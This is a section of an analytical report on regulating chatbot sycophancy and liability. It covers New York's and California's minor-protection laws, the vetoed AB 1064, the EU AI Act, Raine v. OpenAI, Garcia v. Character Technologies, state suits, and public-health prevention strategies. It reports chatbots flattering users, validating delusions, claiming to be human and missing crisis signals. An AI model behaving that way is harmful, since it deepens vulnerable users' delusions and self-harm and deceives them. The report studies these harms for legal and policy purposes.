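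For adults in New York, the effect depends on which age checks the attorney general accepts. If behavioural prediction of the kind OpenAI uses qualifies, most adults may notice nothing. Otherwise, they will have to use another method, such as a selfie or a document, or settle for the limited version, which couldn't recall a diabetes diagnosis they mentioned the day before. However, an adult who wants a less flattering chatbot could get one by declining the check.

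California's law restricts adults less. An operator can generally rely on the age bracket that a phone or computer supplies, and give adults the ordinary product. It could instead apply the child protections to everyone, but few operators of general-purpose assistants would, because a programmer would face the two-hour daily limit until the operator knew that they were an adult.

An operator can also avoid most of the duties in Adam's Law, including risk assessments, default settings and audits, by excluding children. It must still determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so, and SB 243's crisis protocol still applies to all its users. This option is attractive to a small companion chatbot company with few young customers. When California amended its age-signal law, by contrast, an Assembly committee refused to let developers avoid their duties by barring minors.

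Once an operator has established that someone is an adult, neither law requires it to give that person a less sycophantic chatbot. Allan Brooks, who was 47, would have benefited only if OpenAI had used the safer design for everyone. Operators may do this for some features, since maintaining two versions costs money and few adults would miss a chatbot's claims to be conscious. They are less likely to restrict memory for everyone, because many adults value it.

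### The veto of AB 1064

Newsom had already rejected a stricter bill, AB 1064 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Bloomberg Law's *Children Safety Restrictions on AI Chatbots Passed in California* (2025) reports that legislators approved it in September 2025. The bill would have barred operators from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviours, including encouraging self-harm and putting validation of the user's beliefs ahead of accuracy or the child's safety.

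A language model generates words by probability, so an operator can make harmful replies rare but can't easily make them impossible. Under a strict reading, the bill might therefore have disqualified every chatbot. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 because he feared it would lead to a total ban on chatbot use by minors.

Bauer-Kahan then wrote Adam's Law with two colleagues (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *A Victory for Children*). The new law requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent the listed behaviours, so an operator that has taken them doesn't break this rule just because its chatbot still produces a bad reply. New York's law makes no such allowance, so Newsom's objection applies to it at least as strongly as to AB 1064. If he was right, more operators will exclude minors in New York than in California.

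Supporters can reply that a company shouldn't offer children a chatbot it can't make safe for them. This argument is persuasive for a companion app that depends on emotional attachment, but weaker for a general-purpose assistant, where a teenager could lose help with schoolwork because the operator can't guarantee that the chatbot will never flatter them.

### Industry opposition

The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), a memo from a New York business association, opposed an earlier version of the state's bill in May. It argued that the bill was unworkable, covered useful educational and research tools, and would effectively ban minors from chatbots. The final version exempts research tools but not chatbots that can also discuss other topics, so it only partly addresses these objections.

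In California, a coalition led by the state's Chamber of Commerce called SB 1119 too prescriptive and burdensome, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. TechNet, a trade group, objected that it overlapped with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network said it would impose disproportionate costs on startups. The final law deletes SB 243's separate rules for minors and exempts companies with annual revenue under $500 million from audits until 2032. The exemption protects small companies but delays scrutiny of some companion apps. eSafety found weak safeguards at Chai, Nomi and Chub AI, which shows that smaller companies don't necessarily make safer chatbots.

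Supporters distrust the industry's objections partly because companies have tried to shape the rules themselves. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies have sought to write safety rules that exempt some of their key products. Tech Oversight (2026), a campaign group, praised New York's bill because lawmakers, the attorney general and children's advocates wrote it, rather than technology companies. But the companies' motives don't show that their objections are wrong. We can test the objection that the New York bill's terms are unclear by applying those terms to examples.

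### Three tests of the flattery ban

New York's law doesn't define "flattery" or "sycophancy". California's is narrower and covers only excessive praise or flattery that is "disproportionate to the context".

Suppose a 14-year-old asks a chatbot to check an essay, and it replies that the second paragraph is strong because the evidence supports the claim. Flattery normally means insincere or excessive praise, so the reply should be lawful in both states if the paragraph is good. But an operator would need to judge the essay to know whether the praise was deserved. A cautious operator in New York might remove praise altogether, which would make the chatbot a worse tutor. Saying "I think this is your best paragraph" could also break the rule against personal opinions, even if the praise is accurate.

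Suppose a 15-year-old says that her grandmother has died and that she feels guilty for not visiting more often. The chatbot replies, "You were a loving granddaughter." It can't know this, but few people would call it flattery. Other parts of New York's law create more difficulty, because "I'm heartbroken for you" suggests that the chatbot has emotions, and a question about how she is coping might count as unprompted. The chatbot could still tell her that guilt is common after a death and suggest talking to a relative. Such a reply would resemble those of the "transparent" chatbot that Kim and colleagues tested.

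If she returned the next day, the chatbot apparently couldn't use what she had said about the death unless she mentioned it again. The rule has no stated exception for safety, so it may also stop a chatbot from interpreting a teenager's ambiguous message in light of suicidal thoughts they disclosed the day before. California's definition of memory avoids this problem by excluding information needed for a child's safety.

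Finally, suppose a 16-year-old says that his neighbours are putting thoughts in his head, and the chatbot replies that this would explain what he has noticed. This is the most dangerous of the three replies, and it contains no praise. AI researchers would call the agreement sycophantic, but a court could read "flattery or sycophancy" as two words for fawning praise, and then the reply wouldn't break this rule. California's clause on praise probably wouldn't cover it either, though the operator might have to address it after a risk assessment. AB 1064's wording about validation and accuracy fits this example better than the wording of either law that passed.

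The attorney general could fix much of this by defining sycophancy as endorsing a claim or plan regardless of the evidence, and by stating that accurate praise and ordinary condolences are lawful. Some cases would still be hard to judge. For example, a teenager who says everyone at school is talking about him may be delusional or a victim of bullying.

### Vagueness

*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Gluck as saying it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Under the US Constitution, a court can strike down a law if it doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. Courts usually tolerate more vagueness when the penalties are civil, as they are here, but less when a law affects speech.

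Elon Musk's company xAI has made this argument against Colorado's AI Act, a broader law. In its complaint, xAI says the Act leaves key terms undefined and invites arbitrary enforcement, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*. An operator could argue much the same about New York's ban on sycophancy. The argument would be harder to make against the ban on sexually explicit conduct, which uses a definition from federal law.

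New York's attorney general has unusual influence over what the law will mean. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet supporting the bill, says that the bill's sponsors wrote it with her office. The office can issue regulations and decides whom to sue. This involvement should help it write sensible rules, but the law doesn't require it to issue any, so operators may have to guess what the law requires. Lawmakers could also revise the text. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) notes that New York governors can use follow-up bills, known as chapter amendments, to change legislation.

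### Prescribing features or a process

Laws can regulate a chatbot's features by forbidding certain behaviours, or regulate the operator's process by requiring it to look for risks, reduce them and let someone check the work. New York relies almost entirely on rules about features. California's law forbids certain behaviours and also requires assessments and audits.

Rules about specific features are easier to enforce when the feature is clear. An investigator can pose as a teenager, open an account and ask the chatbot whether it has feelings, without relying on the operator's records. But lawmakers have to know in advance which features are harmful, and the evidence of harm is much stronger for sycophancy than for memory. An operator can also obey every rule and still release a chatbot that is dangerous in a way the rules don't cover.

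An assessment process can detect new dangers, including those that arise when an existing chatbot changes. In April 2025, for example, an update made GPT-4o more flattering. Under New York's law, flattering replies to minors would have been violations from the first day. California's law would have required OpenAI to assess the update before release if it materially changed the chatbot's "functionality or performance". OpenAI would have made that judgement itself, at least at first, and might have considered the update a minor change in tone.

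An assessment's value also depends on the tests behind it. California requires operators to describe their methods and, if they rely only on public benchmarks, to explain why. It doesn't specifically require tests of long conversations, even though some models behave much worse in them. A careful assessment could therefore miss the main danger.

Auditors could catch this, because their reports must describe how the operator tested its protections. But they mainly judge whether the operator has followed policies that comply with the law, and an operator could do that without showing that fewer children come to harm. The operator also chooses and pays the auditor, though payment can't depend on the result. The public sees only a high-level summary, and the attorney general needs a reason to request the full report.

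A sensible law would forbid a few behaviours that are clearly harmful and easy to recognise, such as encouraging self-harm or claiming to be human, and require testing for the rest. California's law is closer to this than New York's, but its audits start late and are mostly confidential. New York's law starts sooner and has firmer rules, but it requires no testing before release, so the state's attorney general will have to find violations through complaints or investigations.

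### Free-speech objections

Operators may argue that design mandates violate the First Amendment by controlling what a chatbot can say. Character.AI made a similar argument when it asked a court to dismiss a suit over a user's death. Users may also have a right to receive a chatbot's output. A critic quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* warns that if this output were unprotected, a government could restrict chatbots to its own views on gender or marriage.

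Whether chatbot output counts as protected speech is unresolved. In May 2025, the federal judge in Megan Garcia's case said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that it does. The parties later settled, so the court never decided the question.

If chatbot output is protected speech, the critic's comparison with *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) matters. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The state had studies linking the games to aggression, but the Court said they showed correlation at best and that ambiguous evidence was not enough. The evidence on chatbots has a similar weakness, since nobody has shown that removing sycophancy prevents delusions or suicides.

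Supporters can answer that a chatbot is an interactive product that adapts to a particular child, unlike a game whose script a person wrote. They can also defend some provisions without settling whether a chatbot's output is speech. A limit on session length applies whatever the child and the chatbot discuss. States can already forbid companies from making deceptive statements about their products, and a chatbot's false claim to be human resembles such a statement. Bans on opinions and flattery are harder to defend because they make the legality of a reply depend on its content.

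New York's age checks create a separate problem, since adults must prove their age to get the full product. NetChoice, a technology trade group, has sued on First Amendment grounds to block the state's SAFE for Kids Act, a social media law (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*). The chatbot law uses that Act's age-assurance methods. It sets its own standard in case those rules are not in effect, but a ruling against age checks in general could still weaken it.

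No challenge to either chatbot law is known as of early December 2026, but a ruling on another AI law gives opponents a reason to act quickly. A judge refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed to challenge it, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Because the ruling rested mainly on that delay, it gives little indication of how courts will treat a free-speech challenge to a design mandate. xAI has appealed.

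### The European Union's ban on exploiting vulnerability

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act (2024) has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, so it can protect adults as well as children. The ban applies when a system has the aim or effect of materially distorting the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

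The article is hard to apply to chatbots, partly because a regulator would have to show that the chatbot exploited a particular vulnerability. A sycophantic model usually flatters everyone, and it isn't clear that treating a vulnerable user the same way counts as exploiting that vulnerability. The words "aim or effect" mean that the regulator need not prove the company intended to distort anyone's behaviour. But the regulator would still have to separate the chatbot's influence from that of an existing illness, a difficulty that also arises in the American lawsuits.

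The list of vulnerabilities is also narrow. Schizophrenia could qualify as a disability, but a bereavement or a week without sleep probably wouldn't. Loneliness might count as a social situation, though the Act's examples are extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority. Allan Brooks, who had no diagnosed illness, would be difficult to fit into any of these categories.

Thongbue Wongbandue's case would fit the article better if it had happened in Europe, because the article could cover both his age and his cognitive impairment. Meta could still argue that the persona flirted the same way with users who had no impairment, and that his fall on the way to meet it was not foreseeable. A rule against chatbots claiming to be human would avoid both arguments, because a regulator would only have to show what the persona wrote.

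## Liability: duty of care and defective products

The design laws in New York, California and the EU depend on lawmakers describing the harmful behaviour or the vulnerable group in advance. Under liability law, a court can instead ask after an injury whether the operator was careless or the chatbot was defective, whatever the chatbot did and however old the user was. But the plaintiff has to prove how the injury came about, and the user's vulnerability can make that easier or harder.

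### What a plaintiff has to prove

A negligence claim has four elements:

1. Duty: the law required the defendant to take reasonable care to avoid this kind of harm.
2. Breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable company would have.
3. Causation: the breach contributed to the harm, and the link is close enough for the defendant to be responsible.
4. Damage: the plaintiff suffered a loss that the law compensates, such as an injury or a death in the family.

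Under strict product liability, a plaintiff must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but need not show that the company breached a duty of care. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The state's supreme court held in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) that, under the second test, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury.

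A product can also be defective because the company failed to warn of a danger it knew about or could have discovered. This is a separate claim, since a warning does not excuse a design that the company could reasonably have made safer.

Consumer-protection law prohibits deceptive or unfair business practices. A state that sues under it can often win penalties and a court order by showing that a company misled the public about safety, without proving that the product killed anyone. Private plaintiffs usually have to prove more. In Florida, for example, they must show that a deceptive or unfair practice caused actual damages.

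### The elements in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents make seven claims in *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc., First Amended Complaint*. They allege defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. They also sue for unfair competition, for wrongful death and, on behalf of Adam's estate, for the harm he suffered before he died.

The Raines argue that OpenAI owed a duty of reasonable care to all foreseeable users, including minors who might come to depend on ChatGPT. That duty is open to dispute because American law rarely makes one person responsible for preventing another's suicide. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that a church's counsellors had no duty to refer a suicidal man to a mental health professional. The Raines can distinguish their case from *Nally* because they accuse OpenAI of making the danger worse,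 not only of failing to get help.

The Raines' argument on breach relies heavily on what OpenAI could already do. According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Yet no safeguard ended the conversations, alerted his parents or transferred him to a person. The Raines add that ChatGPT flatly refused some requests that would infringe copyright. This comparison shows that refusal was technically possible, but not that it was the safest response, because ending a conversation may leave a suicidal person alone, whereas refusing to reproduce a song does the user little harm.

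The same refusal rule is the Raines' main example of a safer design. Their complaint is inconsistent about when OpenAI dropped the rule. They first allege that OpenAI replaced it in May 2024 and loosened its policy again in February 2025, but later allege that automatic refusals lasted until February 2025. If the first account is right, Adam never used ChatGPT regularly with the rule in place, because he began doing so in September 2024. The rule could still count as a feasible alternative, because OpenAI had used it before.

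In their failure-to-warn claim, the Raines say that a proper warning would have led them to prevent or monitor Adam's use of ChatGPT and made him more sceptical of it. The claim about the parents is more convincing, because a parent who reads a warning can take a phone away. In experiments, warnings about sycophancy lowered users' trust in a chatbot but did not reliably change their conclusions.

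OpenAI's defence centres on causation. Claims Journal reports that OpenAI's court filing cites the suicidal thoughts Adam had for years before he used ChatGPT. It also says he told ChatGPT that people had ignored his repeated requests for help. Under California law, the Raines must show that a defect in ChatGPT was a "substantial factor" in his death, but not that it was the only cause. This test generally rules out a defect that made no difference to the outcome, so a jury would have to consider whether Adam would still have died if he had used a safer chatbot. His earlier suicidal thoughts make it easier to argue that he would have, but most people who have such thoughts do not die by suicide.

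OpenAI's evidence of another cause comes from what Adam told ChatGPT about his history. That evidence could also hurt OpenAI, because it suggests that the company had the information to recognise the danger, though the jury would need to know when he sent the messages. OpenAI gave the court full transcripts under seal. In an update to its statement on the case, OpenAI says that the family has since chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

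OpenAI also argues that Adam broke its terms of use, which required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited asking about self-harm or trying to get around safeguards, according to Particle News. In its answer, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI blames his death at least partly on his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. It also cites a term against treating ChatGPT's output as a sole source of truth. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI programmed it to act.

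Edelson's reply is persuasive on foreseeability. If OpenAI wrote instructions for how ChatGPT should respond to users who discuss self-harm, as the complaint alleges, it almost certainly foresaw those discussions. The terms are a weak defense for other reasons too, since minors can generally cancel their contracts and courts rarely let a company use standard terms to escape responsibility for a death caused by a defective product.

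### When vulnerability helps a claim and when it hurts

Five doctrines determine what a user's vulnerability does to a claim.

Foreseeability matters for both duty and causation. An operator need not predict which user will come to harm if it can foresee that some users will. The Raines quote Altman's estimate, from September 2025, that about 1,500 people a week had probably discussed suicide with ChatGPT and then died. The estimate strongly suggests that OpenAI could foresee suicidal users, but Altman gave it after Adam's death, and it doesn't show that ChatGPT caused any of the deaths. A direct warning about a particular user is stronger evidence of foreseeability. The anonymous woman who sued OpenAI over her ex-boyfriend's stalking says she sent the company a notice of abuse. Bloomberg Government reports that, according to her complaint, OpenAI called it "extremely serious and troubling"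 but did not restrict his account.

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an intervening cause, a free act that breaks the link between the defendant's conduct and the death. They make exceptions when the defendant had custody of the person, as a hospital or prison does. California also makes an exception when the defendant's wrongdoing caused a mental condition in which the person could not control the impulse to die by suicide.

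Comparative fault divides responsibility between the parties. If a California jury decided that a user was 30% at fault, a $10 million award would fall to $7 million. Since 2023, Florida has barred most plaintiffs who are more than half at fault from recovering anything. Juries compare a child with a reasonably careful child of the same age and experience. They usually hold adults with a mental illness to the ordinary adult standard, though some courts make allowances.

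Misuse defeats a product liability claim only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. People stand on chairs, so a chair manufacturer has to allow for that even if the label forbids it.

A defendant who is liable for an injury is responsible for its full extent, even if the victim was unusually vulnerable. In *Bartolone v. Jeckovich* (1984), a man with minor injuries from a car crash developed a severe psychosis, and a New York appeal court held the defendants responsible for it despite his existing vulnerability. This rule increases the damages a defendant owes after a breach, but it does not help prove that a breach occurred. If the victim's illness was already getting worse, the defendant pays only for the additional harm it caused.

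| Doctrine | Known minor | Adult who disclosed an illness | Adult with no visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability | Strong, because the operator knows it is dealing with a child | Strong, especially if worrying messages followed the disclosure | Depends on what the operator knew about users in general, or on signs that appeared in the chats |
| Suicide as an intervening cause | A court may be less willing to see a free choice | Illness makes the act look less free but gives the operator another explanation | Good earlier health suggests that the chatbot created the crisis, but the act may look more voluntary |
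| Comparative fault | A jury expects only a child's level of care | A jury may blame the user for ignoring medical advice | A jury expects an ordinary adult's level of care |
| Foreseeable misuse | Breaking an age rule is a weak defence if the operator knew the user's age | Confiding in a chatbot is foreseeable even if the terms discourage it | Very long sessions are foreseeable if the operator's data show them |
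| Victim as found | The operator owes for the full harm it caused | The operator owes for the worsening, not for the earlier illness | The operator owes for the full harm, even if a hidden weakness made it worse |

A plaintiff's known vulnerability therefore tends to make duty easier to prove and causation harder. Michael Lines, the bipolar plaintiff, says that he told ChatGPT about his diagnosis, which is good evidence that OpenAI had notice of it. But OpenAI can argue that his mania would have followed the same course without ChatGPT. McGuireWoods (2025) describes a similar claim over the death of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old. His family alleges that OpenAI accumulated extensive data about his suicidal thoughts while ChatGPT continued to validate them.

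Allan Brooks had no history of mental illness, so OpenAI can't blame one for his harm, but he also can't argue that the company should have noticed one. His best evidence may be the transcript, which shows his belief growing over three weeks. Some of the seven suits reported in November 2025 also involved people with no earlier mental health problems (Fortune, 2025).

Operators might also borrow an argument from allergy cases and say that their chatbots are safe for nearly everyone. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, a product that harms only people with an unusual sensitivity generally needs a warning if a substantial number of people have that sensitivity, but is not defective merely because they react badly. The argument would be stronger if sycophancy affected only people prone to delusions, but experiments have found that it also shifts the judgement of ordinary users, though few of them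 suffer serious harm.

### The ruling in Garcia

The most detailed ruling on these questions is the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). Character.AI's maker, its two founders and Google asked the court to dismiss Megan Garcia's suit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, but the judge let most of the claims continue. When ruling on such a request, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim.

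Florida law imposes a duty of care on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk that they can control. Garcia alleged that the defendants knew about the dangers before they released the app, and the judge found this enough to support a duty of care. Garcia also argued that the company owed a duty because it controlled its app, though she conceded that the defendants did not have physical custody of Sewell or control over him, as a hospital has over a patient. The judge noted that she cited no authority for this argument.

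The judge then treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions" within it. She drew on an earlier Florida case in which a crash victim blamed the ride-hailing app Lyft for distracting a driver. Garcia's examples of bad design included the lack of age checks or any way to exclude indecent content, and characters with human mannerisms such as stuttering.

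This distinction between expression and design is hard to apply to a chatbot. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that his neighbours are spying on him. He could sue over the statement itself, which is expression, or over training that rewarded agreement and made such statements more likely, which is design. Plaintiffs will naturally describe their claims as being about design, and judges will have to decide how much that description matters.

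The judge accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. But the company had relied on comparisons with video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model count as speech. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when an AI system decides what content to remove. The judge was "not prepared" to call Character.AI's output speech at that stage, so the company could raise the argument again.

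The judge dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts usually require offensive physical contact for such a claim, and the conduct must target the plaintiff or take place in her presence. Garcia could continue to sue for failure to warn, because she alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers. Her claim for deceptive practices could also proceed, because she alleged that characters insisted they were real people.

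The free-speech group FIRE argues in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the judge examined the First Amendment only superficially, although courts had used it for decades to bar similar claims against other media. The law professor Eric Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early rulings like this may give plaintiffs false hope. Both criticisms are fair cautions about how far the order reaches, since it doesn't bind other courts and the case settled in January 2026 before anyone had tested Garcia's evidence.

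### Product, speech and Section 230 in 2026

No known ruling from 2026 finally decides whether a chatbot is a product, whether its output is protected speech or whether Section 230 shields its operator, though several pending cases could do so.

The largest group of suits is in California. The court order *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) coordinates the Raine and Brooks suits with others, including one by the executor of Suzanne Adams's estate. By December, the group had grown to 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A federal judge let a separate suit by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate continue alongside the state case, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

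In the California cases, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service". According to an article in the National Law Review, this description would be "dispositive" if a court accepted it, but that is true only of the strict liability claims. People can also sue over a service provided carelessly, so the Raines' negligence claims could survive.

Plaintiffs also need evidence that a safer design was feasible. Another National Law Review article points out that generative AI may not fit the usual analysis. An engineer can add a guard to a saw and leave the rest unchanged, but retraining a model to be less flattering may alter its other behaviour. Tests of older models could help plaintiffs. In the *DelusionEval* tests, GPT-4 Turbo endorsed delusions half as often as GPT-4o, which suggests that OpenAI had a safer option for deluded users when it released GPT-4o. But GPT-4 Turbo also discouraged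 self-harm less often, so it would be a poor example for the Raines.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. OpenAI has raised it as a defence against the Raines, according to Particle News. The defence fits a forum that hosts a stranger's post better than a chatbot that writes a new reply. OpenAI's own model generated the reply, though the company might argue that it derives from the user's prompt and other people's writing. The law firm Quinn Emanuel observes in *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) that many early chatbot cases rest on theories that don't depend on Section 230.

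A federal court in Florida may rule on some of these questions in three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. OpenAI also says it could not have known the gunman's plans, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. A victim's widow replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct. If OpenAI wins on foreseeability, the ruling might not help it much in a case like Raine's, where the user allegedly disclosed his intentions.

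In March 2026, a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The verdict suggests that jurors will blame digital design for psychological harm. It doesn't settle whether a chatbot is a product, because a negligence claim doesn't require a product.

### The suits by nine states

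Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects the suit to give other plaintiffs a model to follow and to show lawmakers what they might ban, even if Florida loses.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. Each state sued in its own courts, but they share the same lawyers and, as Bernard and Hendrix note, their complaints contain long identical passages. The states accuse OpenAI of violating consumer-protection laws by misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety. They also allege a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares, in this case health.

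According to *'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026), the states want civil penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. They also want to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it meets safety conditions, a demand that has little to do with psychological harm.

OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that ChatGPT has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) points out that all the allegations may predate ChatGPT for Teens. The states answer that the current version is not clearly safer. A later improvement would weaken the case for a court order but would not excuse earlier deception.

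These suits avoid the hardest question in Raine's case, which is what would otherwise have happened to a particular teenager. Iowa can instead try to prove that OpenAI's statements about safety contradicted what it knew. But a court that focuses on deception might only order OpenAI to describe ChatGPT more honestly. To make OpenAI redesign the chatbot, the states will probably need to prove that the design itself is unfair or a nuisance, or negotiate a settlement. Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures in August 2026 as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state.

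### The dispute in Congress over reasonable care

Congress could settle the question of duty by statute. On 5 August 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a package that includes the Kids Online Safety Act. The Act would require technology companies to "exercise reasonable care" to prevent harm to minors, and hold them legally accountable for promoting material that facilitates eating disorders, drug abuse or sexual exploitation. The House passed its own version in June without the duty of care (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*).

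Supporters of the duty say companies should answer for harm they can foresee. The Senate passed a similar bill by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, so the disagreement is mostly between the two chambers, not the parties. NetChoice objects that the duty would give federal officials more say over what children read. Digital rights groups fear that it would push companies into intrusive age checks, because a duty limited to minors requires companies to know which users are minors, while a duty to all users would not.

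The Senate's duty of care seems aimed mainly at social media. For AI companies, Birnbaum describes narrower requirements, such as privacy safeguards and family accounts that let parents manage a child's use of chatbots. In *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation urges Congress to go further and impose a duty of care on chatbot developers and operators, backed by safety tests with public results. The group argues that OpenAI would probably have caught the missed crisis referrals in ChatGPT for Teens if the law had required such tests.

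Under such a duty, future plaintiffs would no longer have to argue, as Garcia did, about whether an operator owes minors any care. They would still have to prove breach and causation. Public test results could help prove breach and could also reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. The group's proposal covers only minors, so adults like Brooks would still depend on state law.

The two chambers planned to negotiate in the autumn, but no agreement is known.

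### Liability as a way to prevent harm

The main advantage of liability is that it can cover dangers no statute lists. Brooks, a recruiter, could still sue over a chatbot that convinced him he had broken the internet, even though no statute mentioned that danger. Liability also lets the operator choose how to fix the product, and the operator knows more than a legislature about what each change would cost.

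Liability gives an operator the right incentive only if it expects to pay for most of the harm it causes. A safer design saves the operator money only if the change costs less than the losses it would otherwise expect to pay for. Suppose a change costs $50 million and prevents 20 injuries, each causing a loss of $10 million. The change is worthwhile for society because it prevents $200 million in losses. But if the operator expects to pay for only one loss in five, the change saves it $40 million, which is less than the change costs.

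Probably only a small fraction of the harm chatbots cause leads to a lawsuit. A family may never see the conversations, and someone who still believes a delusion won't sue over it. Lawyers also have little reason to take on a case of loneliness or mild dependence, because the damages would be small. The suits that go ahead will tend to involve deaths with long transcripts. Punitive damages can make up for some of the harm that never leads to a suit. The slides *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) note that courts have awarded them when a company knew its product was dangerous and failed to warn users.

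Liability is also slow. Adam Raine died in April 2025 and his parents sued that August, but no verdict is known as of early December 2026. OpenAI has already retired the model he used. But a suit can have effects before the verdict. OpenAI announced parental controls soon after the Raines sued, though publicity may have mattered as much as the threat of damages. The Raines call these changes superficial.

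The doctrines can also reward the wrong behaviour. An operator that looks for signs of illness acquires knowledge that a plaintiff can use against it, so its lawyers may advise it not to look. Courts reduce this incentive by also considering what the operator should have known. Operators may also choose chatbot responses that are easier to defend in court. A chatbot that ends every conversation about suicide leaves fewer damaging transcripts, but some users may lose a way to get help.

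### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A judgment deters an operator even less if the operator can't pay. Character.AI had settled with Garcia but still faced other claims when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. A bankruptcy filing normally pauses lawsuits against a company. Unless insurance covers their claims, people with injury claims then share what remains after secured creditors are paid.

Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that Disney opened the bidding for a licence to Character.AI's technology at $20 million and was hiring much of its staff. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won its platform with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running. If courts valued four deaths at $10 million each, those claims alone would exceed the winning bid. Yet in August 2024, according to Garcia's complaint, the company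 had announced a $2.7 billion deal with Google.

A buyer in a bankruptcy sale can usually take the assets without most of the seller's old debts, so a chatbot can stay on the market while the people it allegedly harmed go unpaid. The buyer would still be liable for new injuries, which gives it some reason to make the chatbot safer, but people with earlier injuries may have to sue someone else. In Garcia's case, the judge allowed claims that Google had supplied a defective component and had knowingly helped Character.AI distribute a dangerous product. Google can afford to pay, but a plaintiff would have to prove what it supplied or knew.

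## Protecting a few users or changing the product for all

An operator that wants to avoid paying for injuries can turn away the users most likely to be harmed, or it can make the chatbot safer for everyone. Public health officials have long faced a similar choice with heart disease and other common illnesses, and much of their reasoning also applies to chatbots.

### Two strategies for prevention

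In *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985), the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose distinguished a high-risk strategy from a population strategy. Under the high-risk strategy, doctors find and treat people at high risk, such as those with high blood pressure. Under the population strategy, a government tries to lower everyone's blood pressure slightly, perhaps by getting food companies to use less salt. Barring vulnerable users from a chatbot is a high-risk strategy, while making the chatbot less sycophantic for everyone is a population strategy.

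Rose saw advantages in the high-risk strategy. People who know they are at high risk are more willing to change, doctors can spend their limited time where it does the most good, and any side effects fall on those with the most to gain. But a large group at low risk can produce more cases than a small group at high risk. In the figures Rose used, women aged 40 or over were far more likely than younger women to have a baby with Down's syndrome, but they had only 13% of the babies with the condition. Women under 30 had the lowest risk but had 51% of these babies, because they had 78% of all births.

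This leads to what Rose called the prevention paradox, in which a measure can do a lot of good for a population but little for each person who takes part. For example, almost everyone who wears a seat belt on a given day would have been fine without it.

Predicting who will fall ill is also hard. Rose cites a British heart disease project in which 22% of the men with both risk factors and early signs of disease had a heart attack within five years, compared with 4% of all the men. But this group was so small that it accounted for only 12% of the heart attacks.

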